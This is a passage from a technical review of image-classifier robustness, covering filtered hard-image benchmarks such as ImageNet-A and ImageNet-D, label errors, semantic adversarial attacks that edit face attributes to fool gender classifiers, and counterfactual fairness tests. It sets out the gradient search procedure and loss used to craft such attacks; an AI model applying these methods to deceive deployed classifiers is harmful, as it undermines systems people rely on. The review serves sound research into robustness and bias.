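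These figures are now out of date. EfficientNet-B7, a large network trained on ImageNet, scored 38.09% on ImageNet-A when Li, Li and colleagues tested it in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021). *Perception Encoder* (2025) presents a family of Meta models trained on billions of web images paired with text. Such models can classify images without training on ImageNet's labels, by comparing an image's embedding with the embeddings of the class names. The largest one classifies 92.6% of ImageNet-A correctly. It scores only 85.4% on the ordinary ImageNet test, probably because that test has all 1,000 classes, including many that are nearly identical.

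| Model | Training data | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 2.2% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 6.1% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| DeiT-base | ImageNet | 28.2% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| EfficientNet-B7 | ImageNet | 38.1% | Li and colleagues |
| SigLIP 2, small | 10 billion web images | 55.0% | *Perception Encoder* |
| SigLIP 2, large | 10 billion web images | 84.3% | *Perception Encoder* |
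| SigLIP 2, largest | 10 billion web images | 90.5% | *Perception Encoder* |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 5.4 billion web images | 92.6% | *Perception Encoder* |

Failures that transferred almost completely between networks trained on ImageNet hardly transfer to the largest models trained on web data. The newer models may do better partly because they have seen similar pictures, or even the same ones. Li and colleagues warned of this in 2021, since web collections and ImageNet-A may draw on the same sites. But this can't fully explain the improvement, because the three SigLIP 2 models learned from equally large collections and score from 55.0% to 90.5%. The larger two also take images at a higher resolution, which helps with small objects.

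### ImageNet-D

Filtering photographs can only find scenes that people happened to photograph. In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied the filter to generated images instead. They combined each of 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, and generated the images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, using prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field".

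CLIP ViT-L/14, a version of the image-and-text model CLIP, correctly classified 93.8% to 95.8% of these pictures, depending on the type of variation, compared with 74.6% of ImageNet photographs. Zhang, Pan and colleagues kept only the pictures that all four source models (three versions of CLIP and an ordinary ResNet-50) misclassified. Graduate students and then 679 online workers checked these, leaving 4,835 pictures.

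Unseen classifiers did badly on the surviving pictures. ResNet-101 was right on 12.6% and the transformer ViT-L/16 on 9.3%, while three versions of CLIP were right on about 22%. These models closely resemble the source models in design or training data. Zhang, Pan and colleagues also varied the number of source models from one to eight. Each added model made the surviving pictures harder for unseen models, though the effect weakened after four.

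They also tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary text. Each model had to choose between the correct label and the wrong label that CLIP ViT-L/14 rated most likely. MiniGPT-4 was right 72.0% of the time, LLaVA 49.7%, LLaVA-1.5 72.0% and LLaVA-NeXT 64.8%. LLaVA's overall score is no better than the 50% expected from guessing. On objects made of unusual materials it was right only 36.3% of the time, so it tended to choose the same wrong answer as CLIP, which is stronger evidence of a shared error than failure alone would be. However, LLaVA's image encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14 itself, so it is hardly an unseen model. LLaVA-1.5 uses another of the four source models as its encoder and still did much better, so a failure in the encoder doesn't always make the whole model answer wrongly.

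These scores can't be compared with CLIP's 22% because they come from a two-label test. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) found that multiple-choice tests give higher scores than a full list of classes, even with four options. Wrong options that a classifier often confuses with the right answer lowered accuracy by 10 to 15% compared with random ones. The ImageNet-D test has a very high rate of lucky guesses, which raises the score, and an unusually tempting wrong answer, which lowers it. All four vision-language models also date from 2023 or early 2024, and given the history of ImageNet-A, newer ones may not fail on the same pictures.

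### Hard pictures and wrong labels

A sceptic could argue that none of these results requires classifiers to share a weakness. Selecting images by a classifier's errors also picks up photographs that have wrong labels, have several defensible labels, or show objects that hardly anyone could recognise, and every classifier will appear to fail on those.

Selecting images that a classifier gets wrong can greatly increase the share with wrong labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs are mislabelled, and the source model disagrees with all 50 wrong labels and is right about 90% of the other 950 photographs. The filter then keeps 145 images, of which 50, or 34%, are mislabelled. An unseen classifier that never made a mistake would still disagree with those 50 labels, so its transfer rate would be 34%.

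When a classifier appears to get an ImageNet image wrong, the label may be at fault. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 images in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Such problems are more common among images selected because a classifier disagrees with the label. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), experts found every type of label problem more often in images that an algorithm had flagged as probably mislabelled than in images it had not. Human raters for *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reviewed predictions that had been counted as mistakes. They judged a significant fraction of them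 correct and could not decide about some others.

Both filtered sets were checked by hand when they were made, but ten volunteers for Li and colleagues later went through ImageNet-A and removed 127 images, or 1.7%. One was labeled "ambulance" but showed no ambulance, and another showed eye masks that had been mistaken for cucumber slices. This count is probably low because the volunteers knew the labels, which makes it easier to see the expected object.

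Volkov and colleagues put the number of mislabelled images in ImageNet-A at 433 or more, or 5.8%. They looked at the 3,541 images on which GPT-5.4, a multimodal OpenAI model, and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer. The shared answer contradicted the ImageNet-A label 14.80% of the time. On ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes, shared answers contradicted the corrected labels only 2.57% of the time. They took the second figure as the rate at which both models are wrong together, and attributed the difference to bad labels:

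(0.1480 − 0.0257) × 3,541 ≈ 433.

They call this estimate a lower bound, but that depends on the two models being wrong together no more often on ImageNet-A than on ordinary photographs. This is doubtful because ImageNet-A was designed to collect images that fool many models in the same way, so some of the 433 may be real shared errors. If the estimate is roughly right, a perfect classifier would agree with about 94% of the labels, and most of the largest Perception Encoder model's remaining errors would be faults in the labels.

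The checks on ImageNet-D were lenient in a different way. Workers could accept a picture if they recognised the main object as an example of the intended category, or if the object could be used as one. Confirming a suggested label is also easier than naming an object without help.

Li and colleagues cropped the images in ImageNet-A so that each object filled a normal share of the picture, and kept the 3,286 that ResNet-50 still got wrong. Two trained people classified 600 of these without being shown the answers. They were right on 79.5% and 76.7%, although both had scored at least 90% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Neither person recognised the object in 47 of the images, and the networks also did worse on the images that people found hard. So selecting images that a classifier gets wrong does collect some that are hard for people too. But the best network in the test was right on only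 49.6% of the cropped set, and a standard ResNeXt-101 on 13.4%.

The objection explains only a small part of the early results, because wrong labels in about 6% of the images and unrecognizable objects in perhaps 8% cannot produce a failure rate of 98%. Real errors also remain on ordinary ImageNet. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), experts reviewed every remaining mistake of leading models, allowing for several correct labels per image, and still judged some of them to be real errors. But for the newest models, bad labels may account for most of the failures on ImageNet-A.

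### From shared failures to causes

Filtering finds pictures that many classifiers get wrong, but it doesn't identify what in each picture causes the error. The dragonfly that a classifier labelled a banana was near a yellow shovel, but its pose, size or lighting could also have caused the mistake, and there is no photograph of the same scene without the shovel for comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues came closest to a test when they changed the colours of a picture that a classifier had labelled a banana. The classifier then labelled it correctly, which is good evidence that colour contributed to the error in that one picture.

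Li and colleagues tested the role of the background on a much larger scale. They used a method that highlights the image regions that contribute most to a prediction. In about 70% of the errors they inspected, the highlighted region did not overlap the object. Cropping away the background and enlarging what was left raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from zero to 25.2%. When they kept the object at roughly its original size, accuracy was 16.9%, so about two thirds of the gain came without enlargement.

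ResNet-50 is a poor choice for this comparison. The images were selected because it misclassified them in their original form, so almost any change would let it get a few right. The result for ResNeXt-101, which played no part in the filtering, is more convincing. Cropping and enlarging the images raised its accuracy from 5.9% to 34.8%. Cropping doesn't help in general. When Volkov and colleagues cropped ordinary ImageNet images to the largest object, every model they tested lost between 5.6 and 11.0 points. The surroundings usually help a classifier, but they mislead it in many ImageNet-A photographs. Most of the cropped images still fooled ResNeXt-101, though, and the experiment doesn't show whether clutter, an unfamiliar setting or some particular object caused the errors that cropping fixed.

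ImageNet-D looks better suited to finding causes because the prompt for each picture names the unusual feature, but that feature may not be what caused the error. For example, CLIP ViT-L/14 mistook a bench in a swimming pool for swimming trunks. The same model correctly classified 95.8% of all the pictures with varied backgrounds before filtering, so an unusual background was rarely enough to fool it. Stable Diffusion also generated each picture from scratch, so the bench itself may have had a strange shape.

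For comparison, Zhang, Pan and colleagues applied the same filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs. The table shows the accuracy of three models on the resulting images.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Filtered ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

Ordinary photographs that passed the filter were even harder to classify than the generated pictures with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials. Wrong labels probably explain some of the difference, since ImageNet has many and the filter concentrates them. Even so, filtering can produce accuracies this low without any deliberate change to the scene. Testing whether the pool caused CLIP's error would require the same bench, photographed at the same angle and in the same light, on a lawn.

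## Searching face attributes for edits that fool a gender classifier

Filtered photographs lack a matched version for comparison, but a face editor can make one. For example, it can add glasses to a portrait of a woman while keeping her identity, pose and lighting the same. If a gender classifier gets the original right and the edited version wrong, something in the edit caused the error. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) used this idea in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, where a search adjusts the attributes of a given face until a gender classifier's prediction changes.

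### The search

The editor G takes the original photograph x and a short list of numbers a, one per attribute. If the first number controls facial hair, zero or less means none and a positive value means some. The classifier then receives the edited face x̃ = G(x, a).

The search needs a loss that is positive while the classifier is right and falls to zero when it errs. Joshi and colleagues adapted theirs from the Carlini-Wagner attack:

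L(a) = max(0, F_y(x̃) − highest F_c(x̃) among the wrong classes c).

This is the margin J with its sign reversed, cut off at zero. (The published formula has the two terms the other way round. That version would be zero for every correctly classified face and leave the search nothing to reduce, so it is presumably a misprint.)

Each round of the search has four steps:

1. The editor produces a face from the current attribute values, and the classifier scores it.
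2. A backward pass through the classifier gives the slope of the loss for every pixel value of the edited face.
3. The backward pass continues through the editor and turns these into slopes for the attributes: ∂L/∂a = (∂G/∂a)ᵀ · ∂L/∂x̃.
4. An optimiser called Adam moves each attribute by roughly 0.01 in the direction that lowers the loss.

The search ends when the classifier's answer changes or it reaches the round limit. It changes only a; the original photograph and both networks stay fixed. The images measure 256 by 256 pixels, so the third step reduces 196,608 slopes to between one and six. With so few numbers to adjust, each usually has to change the image visibly.

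### The editors

Most of the experiments use Fader Networks. A Fader Network has an encoder, which compresses a face into a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the face from that code and the attribute values. During training, another network tries to guess the attributes from the code, and the encoder learns to make this impossible. The decoder then has to take its information about glasses, for example, from a. Joshi and colleagues used these networks in three ways, and added a different editor:

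- In the single-attribute version, a ready-made network changes glasses, age or nose shape.
- In the multi-attribute version, one network changes three attributes at once. Joshi and colleagues trained three such networks and found them hard to train, since facial attributes are difficult to separate from one another.
- In the cascaded version, the face passes through three single-attribute networks in a row, and the search adjusts all three settings together. This avoids the difficult training, but each network loses some detail, so the results are blurrier.
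- AttGAN has no rule against attribute information in the code. Its training instead rewards it for rebuilding the original face accurately and for producing edits in which a classifier can detect the requested attributes. Joshi and colleagues used a ready-made version with 13 attributes and let the search change five or six of them.

The search could set each Fader attribute anywhere from −3 to 3. CelebA's yes-or-no labels correspond to 1 and 0, so a value of 3 represents a much stronger attribute than the labels describe and may well produce a strange face. The limits for AttGAN were −1 and 1.

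### How far accuracy fell

Joshi and colleagues attacked a small classifier with three convolutional layers, trained on 70% of CelebA. They give its test accuracy as 99.7% in the main text and 95.6% in the appendix. The lower figure is easier to believe, because Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, reached 98.4% with a much deeper network, ResNet-18, on a related set of celebrity portraits. The discrepancy makes little difference to the main results, because even at 95.6% accuracy the classifier would get only about 22 of the 500 randomly chosen test faces wrong before any edit.

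The table gives the classifier's accuracy on those 500 faces after the search. The last column is for a control, in which Joshi and colleagues drew ten random attribute settings for each face and kept the one with the highest loss.

| Editor | Attributes changed | Accuracy after search | Accuracy after worst of ten random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader, single | Glasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader, single | Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
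| Fader, single | Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader, multiple | Glasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader, multiple | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Fader, multiple | Glasses, age, smiling | 3.0% | 87.0% |
| Fader, cascaded | Glasses, age, nose shape | 18.0% | 55.6% |
| Fader, cascaded | Age, nose shape, eye shape | 20.0% | 93.0% |
| AttGAN | Glasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
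| AttGAN | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

The gender classifier got almost no answers right when one Fader Network changed three attributes. The same search also worked on an age classifier of the same design, though less well. Changing a single attribute lowered its accuracy to between 48% and 70%, and changing three with one network lowered it to between 7% and 28%.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that searching over more attributes is more effective. They also tested this on a simpler problem, using a small network that separated noisy images of the digits 0 to 4 from images of 5 to 9. When they restricted the attack to k directions in pixel space, accuracy fell as k rose. They also prove a bound on the error of a linear classifier that depends on k. The face results only partly support their conclusion. Editing nose shape alone reduced the gender classifier's accuracy to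 14.0%, but accuracy was higher under both cascades that included nose shape. A perfect search over three attributes should do about as well as a search over one of them, so some of these figures probably reflect how well the optimiser worked.

### The random-edit control

In most rows, ten random edits did little harm, leaving accuracy between 81% and 96%. Joshi and colleagues infer that the search is good at finding settings that fool the classifier, and that the classifier is robust to the small errors an editor makes when it rebuilds a face. The inference about robustness is reasonable for most of the Fader Networks, but the one about the search is less certain because the single-attribute results are hard to reconcile with a fair comparison.

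With one attribute, the search moves along a line from −3 to 3, which ten random points cover fairly well. Yet the age search fooled the classifier on about 65% of the faces, while ten random ages fooled it on about 4%. If both had used the same range, the settings that fool the classifier would fill less than 1% of the line for a typical face. The random values more likely came from a narrower range, such as 0 to 1, but Joshi and colleagues don't report it. If the range was narrower, the random edits were weaker than those in the search, and some of the gap between the two columns is due to edit strength.

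The search also had far more attempts than the random draws did. It changes an attribute by about 0.01 per round, so going from no glasses to glasses takes around a hundred rounds, and the classifier scores a new face in each one. For age, chubbiness and pale skin, ten random draws left accuracy at 81%. If all faces were equally easy to fool, a hundred draws would leave it at about 12% (0.81¹⁰ ≈ 0.12). Real faces differ, so the true figure would be higher, but ten draws are too few to show how much the gradient helped.

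The AttGAN results have a different problem, which is that the search did worse than random edits when five attributes could be changed. The classifier's accuracy was 32.8% under random edits and 70.4% under the search. Settings that fooled the classifier were evidently common, and the search missed many of them, perhaps because it got stuck near the original face. The 70.4% therefore reflects the search's failure more than the classifier's robustness. Joshi and colleagues cite the drop from 70.4% to 39.4% as a benefit of adding eyebrows as a sixth attribute, but the same addition raised accuracy under random edits from 32.8% to 40.4%. With six attributes, the one-point difference between the search and random edits is well within chance for 500 faces.

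Random edits like these would still be the right control for a transfer test, provided they were as strong as the searched ones.

### Whether people would still agree with the label

Nobody checked how people would label the edited faces. An edit counts as a success whenever it changes the classifier's prediction, on the assumption that people would still give the face the same label. This is plausible for glasses, but doubtful for a moustache on a woman or a large change to the nose's shape. Even adding glasses may change other features, for example by making the jaw heavier if most of the people with glasses in the editor's training photographs were men. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the attributes are hard to separate.

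Other evidence suggests that such searches do exploit real gender cues. *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ran a related search with AttGAN against a ResNet-50 gender classifier and found that the lipstick and beard attributes moved most on average. People also use both as signs of gender, so if the change is large enough, they might agree with the classifier's new answer.

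Luo and colleagues made much smaller changes, however. Their main attack took 200 steps of 0.25/255, so no attribute could move more than about a fifth of the way from absent to present. They also restricted changes to the attribute that the classifier was meant to detect. People would probably keep their original answers for most of these faces, yet the attack fooled the gender classifier 88.2% of the time. Part of that success came from faint pixel noise that the attack also added. People may not notice a beard added at a fifth of full strength, in which case it is hardly a semantic edit.

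### The comparison with pixel noise

Joshi and colleagues also compared their attack with pixel-noise attacks and with a search over shifts, rotations and similar distortions of the whole image.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0% |
| Three attributes | 1.0% |
| One attribute | 14.0% |
| PGD | 26.2% |
| Shifts and rotations | 41.0% |
| FGSM | 91.6% |

To make the comparison fair, they let the noise attacks change every pixel value by up to the largest change their best attribute attack made to any pixel value. This limit was ε = 1.74. Since pixel values ran from −1 to 1, that is 87% of the full range, or about 222/255, compared with the usual 16/255 or less.

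At ε = 1.74, an attacker can set any pixel to any value between −0.74 and 0.74, which is enough to replace a woman's portrait with a slightly faded portrait of a man. A competent attack should succeed every time under this limit, as Carlini-Wagner did. The poor results for PGD and FGSM must be due to how the attacks ran. FGSM, for instance, uses the gradient at the original image, which doesn't predict how the classifier responds when pixels change by most of their range.

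Luo and colleagues tested the same methods under a limit of 1.5/255, more than a hundred times tighter. FGSM fooled their gender classifier 56.3% of the time and PGD 65.3%. At 4/255, both succeeded more than 97% of the time. They used a different classifier, but these results make it very doubtful that attribute edits are generally stronger than pixel noise.

### Naturalness as a defence

Joshi and colleagues report that the classifier still correctly classifies some edited faces with severe artefacts. They take this as a sign that neural networks tolerate large semantic changes much better than pixel noise, and ask whether "naturalness" is a strong defence.

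The damaged faces are weak evidence for this. The search stops at the classifier's first wrong answer, so it makes the largest edits to faces that the classifier keeps getting right. That alone means the faces that never fool the classifier will have the worst artefacts. The damaged faces also look unnatural, so they can't show that looking natural protects a classifier.

The idea makes more sense for defences that force every input to look natural. Joshi and colleagues mention DefenseGAN, which protects a classifier from pixel noise by using the images that a generator can produce. The defence in *Defending Adversarial Attacks via Semantic Feature Manipulation* (2020) similarly moves suspicious images towards the manifold of normal ones. Luo and colleagues happened to test this principle in an ablation that switched off parts of their attack. Their attack changes the attributes and also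 adds noise, which it applies to the photograph before the editor processes the face. The table shows how often each version fooled four classifiers.

| What the search could change | Eyeglasses | Goatee | Age | Sideburns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (editor only) | 0.02% | 3.49% | 0.15% | 3.32% |
| Pixels | 1.83% | 13.58% | 6.10% | 12.51% |
| Attributes | 32.67% | 83.59% | 90.90% | 67.97% |
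| Both | 68.20% | 90.51% | 90.38% | 87.08% |

PGD noise added directly to the finished photograph fooled the eyeglasses classifier 49.9% of the time. Noise of the same size added before the editor succeeded only 1.8% of the time, even though the search had taken the editor into account. Rebuilding the face evidently removed most of the noise's effect. Changes to the attributes alone still succeeded 32.7% of the time, because the editor turns them into facial features. A defence that makes inputs look natural can therefore stop much pixel noise, but it is unlikely to remove a natural-looking change such as an added pair of glasses.

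The first row of the table is another control that Joshi and colleagues lacked. It shows that AttGAN causes few errors when it rebuilds a face without changing it, at least for these classifiers.

### No unseen classifier

Joshi and colleagues' study is white-box throughout and never tests the edited faces on an unseen classifier. The age classifier isn't such a test, because it predicts age instead of gender and they ran a separate search against it. The fall in accuracy to 1% means that, for almost every face, the search can find an edit that fools one small network. Other networks might make errors at quite different attribute settings.

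A transfer test would have required only a second gender classifier and the 500 edited faces. The transfer rate may be modest, because the search stops as soon as the classifier's prediction changes. Each face therefore ends up just across that classifier's decision boundary, and a second classifier with a slightly different boundary could still label it correctly. The rate could be higher if both classifiers were trained on CelebA.

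### Later searches on face classifiers

Luo and colleagues didn't try their edited faces on unseen classifiers either. Their purpose was to diagnose a given model, and they say that attacks without access to the model's internals need more research. They say their method improves "transferable robustness", meaning that a classifier retrained on their examples also resists other attacks. Retraining raised an eyeglasses classifier's accuracy on PGD images from 50.6% to 86.9%. Retraining instead on examples from Joshi and colleagues' attack lowered it to 16.5%.

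Their comparison of two networks that locate points on a face, such as the corners of the eyes, bears indirectly on transfer. The networks had the same design, but one learned from real photographs and the other from computer-generated faces. Both were most sensitive to much the same attributes, including moustaches and glasses. This suggests a shared weakness that doesn't depend on shared training images, though the shared design might explain it. We also can't tell from averages over many faces whether a particular edit that fools one network would fool the other.

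Wang, Duan and colleagues repeated Joshi and colleagues' AttGAN search against their own ResNet-18 gender classifier. Changing age alone fooled it 34.2% of the time, and changing the six attributes used in the original study fooled it 85.8% of the time. The method therefore works on a larger network too, but they ran a new search against that network, so the result isn't evidence of transfer.

Their own attack uses a diffusion model without a list of attributes. It inverts a photograph into noise, then adjusts the noise, the diffusion model or both. The loss rewards a change in the classifier's scores and penalises visible differences from the original. The edits often have no obvious name, so they are only loosely semantic.

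One version, called black-box, takes its gradients from a network trained on ImageNet objects instead of the face classifier. It fooled the gender classifier up to 97.4% of the time. This is weak evidence of transfer from one network to another, because the attack keeps checking the gender classifier's answer and continues until that answer is wrong. It also badly damages the images, and almost any damage will eventually make a two-class classifier change its answer. The images' Fréchet distance from real portraits was above 225, compared with 96 for the six-attribute search and 31 between two sets of real portraits.

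Wang, Duan and colleagues ran a proper transfer test, but on identity instead of gender. Their source model was a ResNet-18 that recognised 307 celebrities. They made 500 images with each attack, including Joshi and colleagues' search over age, and tested them on three other networks: ResNet-101, MNasNet and DenseNet-121. They published the success rates only as a chart. Their black-box version did best, which they attribute to its not needing exact information from the target model. It also damaged the images most, with a Fréchet distance of at least 94, compared with about 37 for the white-box version. They had no control with equally heavy random edits, so general damage could explain the result just as well. They also don't report how often the three networks misidentified the unedited portraits.

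Another test raises doubts about whether the visible edits caused the errors. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, raised the identity classifier's accuracy on the black-box images from zero to 32.8% and left its accuracy on unedited portraits at 100%. About a third of the errors therefore depended on details that ordinary compression removes, whereas a visible change such as an older face would survive it.

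An earlier attack needs no gradients from the classifier. In *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained an editor without attribute labels, looked for parts of its latent code that each controlled one visible feature, and picked out four: lighting, smiling, beard and age. They then tried random changes to one feature at a time against a ResNet-50 that identified people in CelebA with 81.3% accuracy. They call some edits "universal" because the same change fools one classifier on many images. ResNet-50 is the only face classifier in their set-up, so their results don't show whether these edits fool others.

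In other searches, people describe the attributes in words or use a diffusion model to discover them. In *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023), a user types in attributes, and the search adjusts the strength of each until a face classifier fails. Like Luo and colleagues' method, it is meant to diagnose one chosen model. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) ranks edits by their effect on the scores of a gender classifier and an age classifier, then adds edited faces to the training data. This raised the gender classifier's accuracy on people with makeup from 91% to 95%, and the age classifier's accuracy on people with a fringe from 68% to 96%. The second gain suggests that the age classifier's weakness came from its small training set of 1,000 photographs, so edits that exploit it might not fool a classifier trained on more varied data. By contrast, *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024)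 reports that wording found by attacking an animal classifier also raised a race classifier's error rate, from 25.0% with random words to 53.3%.

Semantic attacks on face recognition systems go back at least to *SemanticAdv* (2019), which edits single attributes and tests whether the edited faces fool systems they were not made for. It is unrelated to the colour shift of the same name. A recent example is *DiffAttack* (2026), which retrains a small part of a diffusion model to change the identity that a system assigns to a face. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) found that faces made to fool one recognition system fooled another much less often.

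## Controlled face edits that measure average effects

A search like that of Joshi and colleagues picks a different edit for each face, so its success rate doesn't show how a classifier responds to glasses or makeup in general. Other experiments apply the same edit to many faces and record how often the classifier's answer changes, or flips. Most of them come from fairness research, which tests whether a feature such as hair length affects a prediction when it shouldn't. These experiments are useful for studying transfer because nobody has fitted the edits to a particular classifier. Researchers can give the same edited faces to several classifiers and compare the responses.

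### Moving a face along one direction

*Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2019) tested a classifier that detects smiles in CelebA photographs. On real photographs, it wrongly detected a smile on 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup and 12.3% of those without. Makeup may not be the cause, since people who wear it also tend to differ in hair, age and gender. An edit that changed only the makeup would show whether it is.

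To make such edits, Denton and colleagues trained a GAN on CelebA, along with an encoder that estimates the latent code of any photograph. For each attribute they collected 800 codes of faces that had it and 800 of faces that didn't. They then fitted the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The attribute direction d is the vector of length one at right angles to this boundary. Starting from a random code z, they generated the faces

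G(z + λd), with λ between −1 and 1.

The attribute gets stronger as λ rises and weaker as λ falls. If young people smiled more often in the photographs, the direction for "young" would also add some smile. To prevent this, Denton and colleagues gave both groups of codes equal shares of smiling faces, and they balanced the groups by gender as well.

Write f for the classifier's smile score and y for its answer, 1 for a smile and 0 for none. The two main measures are averages over many random codes:

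- score sensitivity: the mean of f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))
- classification sensitivity: the mean of y(G(z + d)) − y(G(z))

The second is a net figure, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. If an edit changes the classifier's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" on 50 of 1,000 faces and the other way on another 50, the net figure is zero although 10% of the answers changed. Denton and colleagues therefore also counted the flips in each direction.

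Denton and colleagues found that the classifier's answer could flip when they changed age, makeup, stubble or hair colour, even though the mouth looked nearly the same. They published the flip rates only as charts. The effects were larger on faces that started with a score between 0.3 and 0.7, so a flip rate depends partly on how many borderline faces the sample contains. Two classifiers that respond equally to makeup can therefore have different flip rates. They tested only one classifier, with an accuracy of 89.3%, so their results don't show whether the same edits fool other classifiers.

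### Entangled attributes

The main threat to these experiments is that editing one facial attribute tends to change others that often appear with it in the editor's training photographs. Researchers call such attributes entangled. Denton and colleagues' makeup edit, for example, often altered the hair too, and sometimes added or removed a beard.

Newer editors have the same problem. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method whose edits can change hair colour, gender and makeup at once. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) compares two diffusion editors that failed in opposite ways when adding facial hair. One pasted beards onto women's faces, with visible artefacts, and had a flip rate of 74.8%. The other mostly left the faces unchanged, because its training data contains hardly any bearded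 women. Its flip rate was 1.3%, so a flip rate can evidently depend as much on the editor as on the classifier. When changing whether a face was male, the second editor kept the hair length and removed the makeup.

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used human ratings to correct for entanglement. They generated 5,000 random faces with StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, and paid online workers to rate their attributes. They fitted the attribute directions to these ratings because labels from another classifier would have brought in that classifier's biases. They then adjusted each direction to be at right angles to the uncorrected directions of all the other attributes. Before this step, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, an effect that was much weaker afterwards.

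Some entanglement remained, so five workers rated every edited face on each of eight attributes. Balakrishnan and colleagues took these ratings, rather than the settings they had given the generator, as the truth about each image. If they had tried to generate a woman and people saw a man, the face counted as male. They then fitted a regression to the classifier's errors. In its simplest form it is

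error = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + noise,

where each x records whether people saw a given attribute. The coefficient for long hair estimates its effect on the error rate with beard, makeup, age and the rest held constant. (Their final analysis used the logistic version, which suits outcomes that are either right or wrong.)

Suppose, for example, that longer hair by itself raises a classifier's error rate on men by 6 points, a beard lowers it by 8, and the hair edit adds a beard to half of the men. A simple before-and-after comparison would show a rise of only 2 points. Because the ratings record which men gained a beard, the regression can recover the full 6. Something similar probably happened in the real experiment, where longer hair had a negligible effect on errors for men. Balakrishnan and colleagues suspect that this is because the edit often gave them beards.

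The regression can correct only for attributes that somebody rated. After collecting the ratings, Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed that editing a dark-skinned man's face to look like a woman's tended to add earrings, which a gender classifier could use as a cue. No one had rated earrings, so the regression could not separate their effect from those of other attributes. The method also needs many ratings; this study used 520,000, which cost about $6,200 at 1.2 cents each.

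Automatic checks are cheaper but less independent. *CounterFace* (2024) uses automatic verifiers to look for artefacts and unwanted changes. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* used CLIP to measure which attributes had changed in 1,000 edited faces, and found that mostly the intended attribute had. But CLIP had also supplied the editing directions, so if it associates beards with age, the edit and the check will contain the same mistake.

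### Two gender classifiers on the same faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues generated 1,000 sets of eight matched faces, one for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. They removed faces that looked fake or ambiguous, and then those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 images. They tested two ResNet-50 gender classifiers on these images, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a dataset with a more even mix of people.

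The two classifiers made similar errors. Both were wrong more often on women than on men, and more often on women with short hair than on women with long hair. Both did best on young and middle-aged adults. Skin tone had a negligible effect on either once the regression accounted for the other attributes.

On real photographs of members of parliament, the same two classifiers did much worse on dark-skinned women than on anyone else. Almost none of the light-skinned women in those photographs had short hair, so a classifier that associates short hair with men would appear to be biased by skin colour. Results on the matched faces, which separate the effects of hair length and skin colour, suggest that hair length better explains the errors.

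This is reasonable evidence of a shared weakness, and shared training photographs can't explain it. The weakness might come from the classifiers' shared design, or from women having longer hair than men in most collections of photographs. Part of the gender gap also depends on the threshold. At the usual 0.5, most errors were on female faces, but the classifiers made the fewest errors overall at 0.8. The two classifiers had similar error rates for each group of faces, but they may not have been wrong about the same faces.

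*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extended the approach to identity verification, using 48,000 pairs of synthetic faces and 555,000 human annotations. All three verification models were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on white ones, which makes them another set of models with similar weaknesses. This doesn't contradict the result for skin tone, because changing race alters much more than skin and verification is a different task.

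### Diffusion editors and changes in training

In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion editor that follows written instructions, to change the apparent sex of people in real photographs. They counted how often this changed a blond-hair classifier's answer. Five annotators compared each edited CelebA photograph with the original, and at least three had to accept the edit, which left 230 of 720. In a similar set, made from another collection of celebrity photographs to test a smile classifier, 144 of 632 passed.

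When the editor made a woman look like a man, it tended to remove her makeup too. The annotators' instructions allowed this because otherwise too many pairs would have failed. The flip rates therefore measure the combined effect of sex and makeup. For classifiers trained in the ordinary way, the rate was 10.3% for blond hair and 18.1% for smiling.

Jung and colleagues also retrained the blond-hair classifier in other ways. One method, counterfactual pairing, trains the classifier to respond alike to a face and its sex-changed version. Their own method adds an ordinary classifier as a "teacher" and trains the new classifier to copy the teacher's average response to the two versions. They tested all three classifiers on a second edit, which changed only hair length.

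| Training | Accuracy | Flips when sex changes | Flips when hair length changes |
|---|---|---|---|
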